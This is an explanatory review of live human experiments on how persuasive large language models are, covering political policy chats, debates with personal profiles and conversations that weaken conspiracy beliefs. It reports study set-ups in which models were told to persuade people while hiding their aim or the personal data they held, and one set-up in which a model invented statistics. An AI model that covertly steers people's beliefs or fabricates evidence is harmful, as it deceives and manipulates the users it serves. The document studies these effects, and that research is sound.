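# How persuasive language models are without persuasion training: what live human experiments show

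## What do these experiments measure, and what would show adaptive skill?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well they persuade people. A paid participant chats with a model that argues for a policy, disputes a belief or asks for a donation, and the researchers measure how much the participant's opinion or behavior changes. The models have often done as well as human persuaders or better, mostly with only a written instruction and no training in persuasion.

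A language model may be persuasive in these experiments either because it adapts well to the person it is talking to, or because it has a very large stock of existing arguments and delivers them faster than any human can type. Which explanation is right affects how much more persuasive a model could become if a developer trained it on the outcomes of such conversations.

### What "zero-shot" means for a chatbot

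Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and so picks up facts, styles and a great deal of political argument that people have already written. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer then trains it on example conversations until it takes turns and follows instructions. This step, called chat tuning, is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would like, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

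Zero-shot persuasion here means persuasion by a model that has been prompted to persuade but not trained specifically to do so. The prompt may be long and clever, and the model may have had any amount of general training.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and their relatives all went through general post-training at OpenAI, by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. This training could have made them more persuasive without anyone intending it, because raters who prefer clear and confident answers reward habits that also persuade people. So a strong zero-shot result does not show what a model learned from pretraining alone. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the largest set of experiments discussed in this field so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared two releases of GPT-4o that they took to be equal in scale. The release with newer post-training was 3.5 points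 more persuasive on a 100-point scale.

The same team also gave ten openly available models of different sizes identical chat tuning on 100,000 everyday conversations from a public dataset. This makes the models comparable with one another, but all of them have still had post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues use "base" for any model without persuasion training, while elsewhere in the field it means a model that has only been pretrained. None of their conditions used a model of that second kind.

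### The standard experiment

Later studies have borrowed their design. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI), ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with 19 models and 707 political statements. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the headline figure of 76,977 participants counts participations. All were UK adults whom the team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies.

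A participant first writes a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 screens out anyone whose answer is incoherent. Participants learn from the consent form that the study may involve a conversation with an AI model. Software then picks one policy statement at random, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant answers three questions on scales from 0 to 100: how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. They also explain their view in a text box.

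The first study then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Three quarters had a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of the statement. One in twenty instead read a static message, a persuasive text of about 200 words. The remaining fifth formed the control group. Most of them also chatted with a model, but about dogs, cats, working from home or iPhones, so their experience differed from the first group's mainly in that the conversation wasn't meant to change their political views.

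Random assignment also determined which model each participant talked to, whether the model received personal information about them, and which of eight persuasion strategies its prompt described. The strategies included leading with facts and evidence, telling stories, and listening at length before arguing. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Every prompt named the position to argue for and instructed the model not to reveal its aim. If the participant already agreed, the model was supposed to make them agree more.

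Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after two and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again, explained any change in their answers, rated the conversation and read a debrief on the model's goal.

Suppose that 1,000 people discuss net zero with the model and 1,000 people, the control group, discuss dogs. Both groups start at an average agreement of 50. The first group finishes at 60 and the control group at 52. The first group rose by 10 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points (pp). The control group may have risen because people used the scale a little differently the second time, or because writing out their reasons shifted them slightly.

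Real groups never start exactly level, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for the starting point. In simplified form, they fit the equation

after = a + b × before + τ × treated

where "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the controls. The number τ is the persuasive effect. Including the earlier score also makes the estimate more precise, since much of the spread in final answers comes from people who were for or against the policy all along.

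An effect of 8 pp is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in five may have moved 40 and the rest not at all. The effect also depends partly on who was in the sample and how divided they were at the start, because a participant who starts at 95 cannot move up by more than 5.

### Three routes to the same score

A participant might rate net zero at 40 because she expects her heating bill to rise. A model could move her to 50 in quite different ways.

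- **Fixed delivery.** The model presents the falling cost of wind power, the health benefits of cleaner air and the damage from floods. It would have said the same to a man worried about turbines on his local hill. A live conversation can still be fixed delivery, handed over in instalments.
- **Responsive selection.** She mentions her bill, and the model picks out of its stock the arguments it has about gas prices and insulation. For this it needs her last message and little else.
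- **Planned interaction.** The model starts by asking what worries her. It learns about the bill, and also that she distrusts government forecasts. So it leaves the official projections out, gets her agreement that imported gas is a risk, and raises the 2050 target only after that. The early moves are there for the sake of the later ones.

The questionnaire records a rise from 40 to 50 in all of these cases. The basic difficulty with a before-and-after score is that it measures the size of a change but not how the change came about.

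Transcripts give only limited evidence of whether a model is adapting to a participant. A question from the model could be part of a plan or a polite habit left over from chat tuning. An argument that fits the participant well may have been chosen for her, or it may be one of thirty that the model tried. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, raise this second possibility as one explanation for why persuaders who make more factual claims tend to persuade more. With more claims, a participant is more likely to encounter the argument to which she is most receptive. Their data cannot separate this explanation from two others, that each claim adds a little or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the first explanation is right, a model can appear to tailor its arguments to a person when it is only making many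 of them.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, argue more broadly that a model can succeed in an open-ended persuasion study by using memorised arguments or standard rhetorical techniques, or just by telling people something they did not know. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for understanding what other people know and want.) Unless the researchers control what the model knows about its listener, its success is not evidence that it worked out what the listener knew or wanted.

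The prompts in the standard experiment make the categories even harder to separate. The prompts for seven of the eight strategies, including the fact-heavy one, include an instruction to stay flexible enough to respond to what the user says, so no conversation under them is a clean case of fixed delivery. The listening strategy, known as deep canvassing, comes closer to planned interaction because the model is supposed to draw out the person's views, reflect them back and only then argue. But the model may not plan even when the prompt calls for it, and a poor result for deep canvassing could mean either that planning doesn't help or that the model planned badly.

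### Tests that can separate them

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change something that one explanation requires and another does not. The table lists six such changes. Its predictions follow from the definitions above and assume a persuader that uses only one route, though real persuaders probably mix them.

| Change to the experiment | Fixed delivery predicts | Responsive selection predicts | Planned interaction predicts |
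|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the conversation with a fixed text of similar length and content | Little change | A drop, because a text cannot answer objections | A drop, because a text cannot ask questions or build on the answers |
| Withhold personal information | No change | Little change if people voice their objections in the chat | Some loss, smaller if the persuader asks good questions |
| Remove facts | A large drop if the stock arguments are factual | A large drop, for the same reason | A smaller drop: questions, values and the order of moves remain |
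| Limit the length and speed of replies | A large drop, roughly in line with the arguments lost | A moderate drop: fewer arguments, but relevant ones | A small drop if the number of turns stays the same |
| Hide the participant's views in a task that depends on them | No difference, and poor results either way | Success when the views are visible, failure when nobody volunteers them | Success in both cases, because the persuader finds out |
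| Train the persuader on outcomes | A gain from stronger or more numerous arguments, which soon levels off | A gain from better choices among possible replies | A gain mainly from training on whole conversations |

The fixed text in the standard experiment was 200 words long, while a conversation lasted several turns. If the conversation persuades more, it might be because the model responded to the participant or because it said more. A cleaner comparison would give one participant the arguments that a model had produced for someone else. Both participants would then read the same amount, and only the fit to the person would differ.

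Withholding personal information from a model is a limited test of whether it adapts to the participant, because the model can still read what the participant types. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's starting score and written reasons in half of the conversations. In later studies, they added age, party, education and similar details. If this information adds little to persuasion, that is evidence against the value of knowing a participant's background in advance, but the model may still have adapted during the conversation.

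The standard experiment has no condition that removes facts. The closest comparison is between the fact-heavy prompt and the others, but adding facts doesn't test the same thing as removing them. A prompt that calls for studies and statistics may also change the tone, length and apparent authority of what the model writes. A direct test would forbid checkable claims, hold length constant, and measure how much of the persuasive effect remained.

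The most direct test of the volume explanation limits throughput, the rate at which a persuader can produce text. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to messages of roughly 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, to match the pace of expert human debaters. If the model's advantage comes from quantity, these limits should remove it. But short messages also leave less room to acknowledge a worry or explain a point properly, so a fall in persuasion would not by itself show that volume was the only cause. Counts of claims and participants' own ratings of the conversation provide some of the further evidence needed.

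Moore and colleagues built the game that most tightly controls what a persuader knows. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing facts about them. The target is missing four of the nine facts. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. This is the only one of the six tests that penalizes saying too much. In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, it has to ask, and when the target is a computer program, the program answers truthfully but only when asked. Using a program makes the game less realistic because flattery and rhetoric can't sway it, so the team also ran the game with human targets.

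Training is the hardest of the six to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues tried SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. They also trained a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move the participant by the end of the conversation. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted score. This method, called best-of-k selection, can improve the choice of the next message, but only among messages the model would have written anyway, so it cannot select a long plan that never appears in the drafts. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations has no such restriction in principle, since it changes which replies the model tends to write. Even then, a gain proves little about adaptation until somebody checks what changed, because the model could have learned to ask better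 questions or to pack in more statistics.

Every test has a loophole, so the pattern across them matters more than any single result. Good evidence of adaptive skill would be a persuader that keeps most of its effect when limited to a few words, and that does nearly as well when it must discover a person's views as when it is given them. A persuader that loses most of its effect under both constraints is relying on its stock of arguments, even if it sounds attentive.

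### Limits that the studies share

The participants are people who sign up to answer surveys for money. They report their own views on a slider, usually minutes after the conversation, which does not show how they would vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that weighting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education left the results essentially unchanged, but such weights cannot correct for a willingness to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. Participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for this in studies with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the purpose of the experiment did not alter the results, and even paying them to give the expected answers did not reliably produce demand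 effects. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But a chatbot that argues one side of a question for ten minutes makes the purpose of the study more obvious than most surveys do, so evidence from chatbot experiments is more relevant here. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion in an experiment with 1,500 participants that reused the standard design. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, disclosure should have increased persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their 2026 participants five to ten months later, a small part of the models' effect remained, which is hard to attribute to politeness on the day. Self-selection is the more serious worry. It makes the size of any effect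 outside a paid survey uncertain, though it affects comparisons between conditions less, because every condition draws on the same pool of people.

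## Does a model argue better when it knows who it is talking to?

Political campaigns have long tried to tailor their messages to different voters, a practice called microtargeting. This used to be expensive because someone had to collect the data and write a different message for each kind of person. A language model can write those messages for almost nothing, so researchers worried early on about personalized AI persuasion.

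The two main live experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether personalization makes a model more persuasive. In a debate study, GPT-4 only matched human debaters when it knew nothing about its opponent, but was clearly more persuasive than they were when given six facts about that person. In the much larger British experiments, giving models richer data about participants increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

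### Six facts and a ten-minute debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 US adults through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant filled in a short survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software took the participants who had finished the survey, paired each with an opponent, and drew a topic and a side at random.

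The design had twelve conditions (2 × 2 × 3), with 50 debates in each. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and either saw the six survey answers or didn't. The topic came from one of three groups of ten, which the researchers had sorted by how strongly a separate sample of 60 Americans felt about them.

Participants first had one minute to rate their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

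Because the software assigned sides at random, many people defended a view they did not hold. Salvi and colleagues therefore recoded the scores so that a rise always meant movement toward the opponent. A participant who argued against the proposition keeps the original rating, A, and one who argued for it gets 6 − A. If someone defends school uniforms and their rating drops from 4 to 3, their recoded score rises from 2 to 3, a one-point move toward the opponent.

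*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, includes the full prompts. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences per stage, and not to address the participant directly unless the participant did so first. It wrote its opening without seeing any text from the participant, then received the participant's latest argument before each later stage. In the personalized condition, the prompt also listed the six facts about the participant, with political orientation marked as important. GPT-4 was told to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" to convince the participant, and never to reveal that it had the information.

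The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the top row is distinguishable from zero. It is easy to misread because odds are not percentages of people. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of participants finish at 4 or above after debating a human, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of participants, or 14 more in every 100.

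Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This is the same result expressed as a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 convert to 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. A coin toss would give 0.5. Converted the same way, the interval runs from 56% to 72%.

The absolute changes were small. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants on average moved away from their opponent and toward the side they had been defending. In the preprint, the average change on the five-point scale was −0.22 points after debating a human and +0.14 after debating GPT-4 with data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly persuade themselves, since they write their own case before reading the opposing one. Every group took part in a debate, so the experiment shows how the opponents compare with one another but not how far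 any of them moved people compared with no debate.

### How much of the 81% comes from the data?

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with data to humans without data, so it combines the effect of having the data with the difference between GPT-4 and humans. Later papers have nevertheless cited it as the gain from personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does so to justify giving every model in its experiment a profile. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes the preprint's result the same way.

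Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of that data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, or 49% higher odds with the data. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the data made no difference. Working back from that p-value gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 117% higher odds. The experiment provides decent evidence that the personalized prompt helped, but very little evidence of how much.

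Even in this comparison, the prompts differ in more than the six facts. The plain prompt asks GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate and write an argument, without mentioning persuasion. The personalized prompt adds the facts and an explicit instruction to persuade the opponent, so some of the gain could come from the instruction. A third prompt, with the instruction and either no facts or another participant's facts, would have shown whether it did.

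Human debaters given the same six facts did no better than those without them, and may have done worse. This may be weak evidence about human skill, because the debaters had to read the profile and use it within the same four minutes.

Salvi and colleagues ran the debates through software that counts words by category. GPT-4 wrote more analytically and relied more on logic and facts. Humans wrote longer and more readable texts, said "I" and "you" more, told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust. GPT-4's instructions to be brief and not to address the opponent explain some of these differences. On these measures, GPT-4's texts were almost the same whether or not it had personal data about its opponent. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the data probably changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they leave the mechanism open. If they are right, GPT-4 used the profile to choose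 among arguments it could already make.

GPT-4 also won with less text than its human opponents, writing three to six sentences per debate, so length doesn't explain its advantage here.

The effect of personalization held up on topics where people's opinions were weak or moderate. On topics with the strongest opinions, it was +64.2% with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%, which is too imprecise to show that personalization fails on firm opinions. The grouping is also doubtful. The preprint lists abortion and the death penalty among the topics with the weakest opinions and school uniforms among those with the strongest, and the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the actual debaters felt.

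About three quarters of the participants who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, while those who faced a human guessed no better than chance (52%). People who believed they were debating an AI had 37.4% higher odds (3.0% to 83.3%) of moving further toward their opponent's position. People may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or a well-made argument may have led them to suspect they were debating one. After adjusting for what participants believed, most of the main effect remained, at +70.2% (17.8% to 146.0%).

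Another possible explanation is that humans argue badly for positions they reject. To test this, Salvi and colleagues reran the analysis with only the human opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion. GPT-4 with data was still more persuasive, at +122.8%, but the interval was wide (6.2% to 367.3%) because few debates remained.

The published version's numbers differ little from the preprint's, but its wording changed more. The preprint had 820 participants, because 40 debates between humans with personal data had not yet been run, and its headline figure was 81.7%. It treated the design as 2 × 2, with the topics pooled. The preregistration, the plan the team filed in advance, had listed nine conditions and made the humans with personal data an optional extra. The preprint stated that GPT-4 without data "still outperforms humans", although the difference was not statistically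 significant, whereas the journal version describes it as on par with them.

### Richer data, a much smaller gain

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in the large British experiments in three ways. First, they put the participant's starting score and written reasons in the prompt. In the second study, they also fine-tuned models on a mixture of conversations, about half of which came with the participant's score, reasons and nine other pieces of personal information, including age, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. Finally, in the second and third studies, they trained the reward model on a similar mixture and randomized whether it received the participant's information when choosing a reply.

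Persuasive conversations that used personal information moved people 0.43 pp more on average than those that didn't, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This average combines separate estimates for each study, type of model and type of training, with more weight on the more precise ones. No single method gained more than 1 pp. The average persuasive conversation in these experiments moved people by 9.4 pp, so the gain from personal information was about a twentieth of the overall effect.

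The interval excludes zero, so personalization helped, but it is narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit under these conditions. The debate experiment could not have ruled one out.

### Why the two studies differ

Sample size may explain part of the conflict. GPT-4 took part in only 300 of the debates and had personal data in half of them. In an experiment that small, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect.

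The two results can be roughly compared on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simpler linear analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, which converts to 9 points. If that gap divides in the same proportions as the odds do, personal data contributed about 6 of the 9 points. On the same assumption, the lower end of the interval for the data's contribution is about 0.3 points, below the British estimate of 0.43. The results are therefore barely compatible, and the larger study should get much more weight in estimating the typical gain.

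The experiments also differed in ways that could make a profile actually more useful in one than in the other. The most important difference is probably how much the model could learn from the participant's own messages. A British participant discussed a policy for around seven turns and was free to say what she thought of it, so by the end a model without her profile could have learned much of what was in it. An American participant had to argue an assigned side. A socialist told to argue against higher taxes on the rich would type arguments she did not believe, and GPT-4 could learn what she did believe only from the six facts.

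The length of the replies matters as well. With one or two sentences per stage, GPT-4 had room for only one point, so a hint about which point would suit the listener was valuable. A model that can write several paragraphs can make several points instead of choosing one. This would explain why a short list of demographics could help in the debates while fuller information hardly helped in the British conversations, but no experiment has varied reply length and the profile together.

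The studies also measured outcomes differently. A single five-point rating misses any shift smaller than a whole step, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three answers on 100-point scales and could detect small shifts. The choice of topics may also explain part of the difference. The debates covered familiar American controversies, where knowing people's party affiliation probably helps a good deal in predicting which arguments will appeal to them. The British experiments covered 707 statements, and for many of them knowing someone's age or party may help much less.

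The studies also used different generations of models, which makes them even harder to compare, because a profile has less to add when the generic argument is already stronger. Salvi and colleagues used a June 2023 release of GPT-4. Without personal data, it did not differ significantly from ordinary people in persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI prompted to lead with information beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 percentage points.

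### Later tests in live conversation

In a small study by Timm and colleagues, participants argued for what they actually believed, which removed one oddity of the debate format. Thirty-three people each took part in six exchanges, four of them debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Every prompt included the participant's opinion, so the personalized version added only demographics and a personality profile. The plain prompt moved people 0.78 points on a seven-point scale and the personalized prompt 0.48, each plus or minus about 0.46. These results are too noisy to show that the added information made the model less persuasive. But Timm and colleagues noticed that much of the text in the personalized replies sympathized with the participant and restated her position, which left less room for facts.

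Their most persuasive set-up, at 1.15 points, used three copies of the model that conferred in private. One worked on the profile, one produced statistics (invented where necessary) and one wrote the reply. This result suggests that a profile is more useful to a model that first works out which detail matters. But the set-up changed the use of the profile, the statistics and the private deliberation all at once, so any of them could explain the result.

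Better evidence that a profile can matter comes from outside politics. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. In half the conversations, it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's demographics and values. Separately, it matched its speaking style to the participant's personality in half the conversations. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same throughout.

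Fitting the arguments to the participant raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's choice (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the manner of speaking to the participant had no reliable effect on rankings. Participants who got the fitted arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

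Since the evidence was the same in every condition, the gain cannot have come from extra facts. But the result is hard to generalize to politics. Nobody starts with a settled view on an anonymous stock, and how a person weighs growth against risk directly affects which stock she should prefer. Her age and education are less relevant to whether Britain should reach net zero by 2050. A profile probably helps most when it includes information directly relevant to the decision.

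In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert recommendations. The results suggest that people are more likely to side with the assistant than with the expert, even when the assistant has no information about them. Yazan recommends that such experiments always include an untailored assistant. Without one, researchers could easily credit tailoring with an effect that the model would have had anyway.

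### A profile is not the same as listening

All of these experiments vary what the persuader knows about the participant before the conversation starts, but not whether it can use what the participant says during it. The British models read every message with or without personal information, so the gain of 0.43 pp measures only what that information adds for a model that is already reading the conversation. It doesn't show whether the value of reading the conversation is large or close to nothing.

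The debate result has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't show whether GPT-4 adapted during the conversation. GPT-4 did better when it had six facts about its opponent, but it could have used them only to pick an opening argument, then continued as it would have with anyone of the same age and party. Neither the word counts nor the final ratings can rule this out.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two kinds of knowledge, though it studied relationship advice and did not measure persuasion. For five days, 992 people talked to a model that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, a summary of their earlier conversations, or neither. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But the two summaries had different effects on how much people disclosed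 and how they received advice, which is a reason to treat them separately.

A direct test for persuasion would independently vary whether a model gets the participant's profile and whether it can read the participant's replies. Models that could not read the replies would continue the conversation with messages written for somebody else. If the profile made a difference only for those models, reading the replies would be a substitute for having the profile.

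It would also help to measure belief more than twice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a platform that asks participants for their view after each turn of a four-turn conversation with GPT-5 about propositions from the dataset that Salvi and colleagues released. Across 255 conversations, beliefs changed from turn to turn in quite different ways, which a before-and-after score would have hidden. Researchers could use records like these to check whether people change their views most just after the model answers something they have said, or at the same rate whatever it replies.

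## Why do conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs?

Two people can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons, so a rebuttal that addresses one person's reasons may be irrelevant to the other. This makes conspiracy theories a good subject for studying whether a model is more persuasive when it responds to what a participant writes.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and a general rebuttal doesn't address the evidence they care about. A language model has information about almost every theory and can respond to the evidence a particular believer offers. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs differently, by the needs they satisfy,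 such as a wish for control, for certainty or for feeling unique. If that is right, facts should have little effect, because the believer wants to go on believing.

### How the conversations worked

In the first of two main studies, American participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or events that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who named no genuine conspiracy theory or gave a rating below 50.

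Software then assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model. The other 40%, the control group, talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the prompt for the treated group, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give the theory up. The participant's explanation served as the first message, so the model could answer it immediately. The three rounds that followed took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers did not limit the length of the model's replies, which often ran to hundreds of words, and did not let it browse the web.

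*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian edition of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's essay for MIT Technology Review, describes how the model handled a claim about the 9/11 attacks. If a participant writes that the hijacked planes cannot have brought down the World Trade Center because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel, the model agrees about the melting point. It then cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says that jet fuel burns hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, enough for towers like these to collapse.

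Another believer in a 9/11 plot might never mention steel and instead blame Israeli agents, citing the "dancing Israelis", a group of men reported to have celebrated that day. A relevant rebuttal would be that the FBI cleared the men of any foreknowledge, not the temperature of burning fuel. *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand's slides about a later experiment, lists the FBI finding among the typical rebuttals the model gave people.

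This is the simplest form of responsive selection. The participant makes a specific claim, and the model answers with a specific rebuttal that someone else worked out years ago.

### The results and their correction

The 2024 paper reported on 2,190 believers, but *Science*, which published it, later issued a warning to readers, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The screened sample for the first study fell from 774 to 748, and the second study has 1,346.

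The main findings did not change. The corrected summary still reports that belief fell by about 20%, that the drop was still present two months later, and that belief in unrelated theories weakened somewhat. Before the correction, the team told Science that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. This independent evidence is more reassuring than the team's reanalysis.

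The 20% fall is relative to the starting score, so a 16-point drop from 80 to 64 counts as 20%. In the original analysis, the persuasive effect was 16.8 pp in the first study (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 pp in the second (10.1 to 14.7), though the decimals deserve little weight after the correction. Both estimates exceed the average of 9.4 pp in the British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but every believer here started at 50 or above and the model always argued downward, so everyone had ample room to fall.

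The original analysis found that belief fell significantly in all but one of the 12 kinds of theory common enough to test. Belief in fraud in the 2020 US election fell by 10.6 pp and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 pp. Belief fell less, by 5.8 pp, among participants who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

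The team asked participants in the first study to rate their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 percentage points.

Average belief in 15 other widespread theories fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. This spillover is harder to explain with specific rebuttals, since the strength of hot steel is irrelevant to whether astronauts landed on the Moon. Participants may have become more careful about similar evidence elsewhere, or they may have lowered all their ratings after a machine corrected them. In the second study, treated participants also said they would be more likely to unfollow accounts that promote their theory, though the researchers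 recorded only their intentions.

### What happens when the model has no facts to offer

The hypothesis that tailoring matters led to the design of the 2024 studies, which gave the model every treated participant's reasons. The studies had no untailored conversations for comparison, so they cannot show how much tailoring contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues did vary this for political opinions, and including people's written reasons in the prompt increased persuasion by less than one point. Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories, because a claim about jet fuel has a specific answer, while a preference for cheap heating over lower emissions does not.

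*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when participants learned beforehand that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it offered factual information without otherwise seeking to persuade, and when it kept its explanations concise. The conversation had no detectable effect only when the AI was instructed to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

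This experiment comes closest so far to directly testing what remains of a persuader's effect when it can't present facts. If GPT-4 had relied on planned interaction, it should have kept a good part of its effect, but it had no measurable effect. A better planner might have done more under the same restriction, but GPT-4's effect in the normal conversations depended on having evidence to present. The result does not show whether that effect came from delivering a fixed set of evidence or from choosing evidence in response to what each person said.

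The version that only gave information suggests that rhetoric around the facts was not essential. The concise version is evidence against the idea that these conversations work only by overwhelming people with claims. A short reply can still contain the one fact that answers a participant's reason for believing, although these replies were concise only relative to the hundreds of words the model otherwise writes at a time.

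The experiment split 1,297 people among eight versions, so each version had at most about 160 participants on average. An experiment of this size can show whether a conversation works, but it could easily miss a moderate weakening of the effect. The results are therefore good evidence that the effect survived these changes, but not that the changes made no difference at all.

*Just the facts* also analyzes the strategies the AI used. Reasoning-based tactics were the only kind that statistically accounted for the change in belief, and participants who said they felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are weaker evidence than the missing-facts result. Strategies vary between conversations partly because participants differ, and people may prefer to think that evidence changed their minds.

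### Old arguments that are new to the listener

Some arguments, such as the point about weakened steel, are familiar to engineers and fact-checkers but new to the person reading them. In their essay, Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that many believers are fairly reasonable people who have never heard a clear, non-conspiratorial explanation of the events that trouble them. Finding one takes time, motivation and some idea of what to search for. Relatives who try to argue with a believer rarely know technical details such as the tensile strength of steel.

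The fact-check in the 2024 paper indirectly supports the view that the model was passing on existing material. A professional fact-checker checked all 128 claims in example conversations from the 11 main groups of theories, and rated 127 true (99.2%), one misleading and none false. GPT-4 Turbo could not look anything up, so if its claims were nearly all true, it must have drawn them from texts it had seen in training, or from simple reasoning about them. The sample was only a handful of conversations out of more than a thousand, but it gives no sign that the model was discovering new arguments.

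In a later experiment, people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory rated how much of the information was new to them on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.1 among those whose model argued against the theory, so they had heard some of the material before, but a good deal of it was new. Committed believers might answer differently, either because they have read more about the theory or because they have read only one side.

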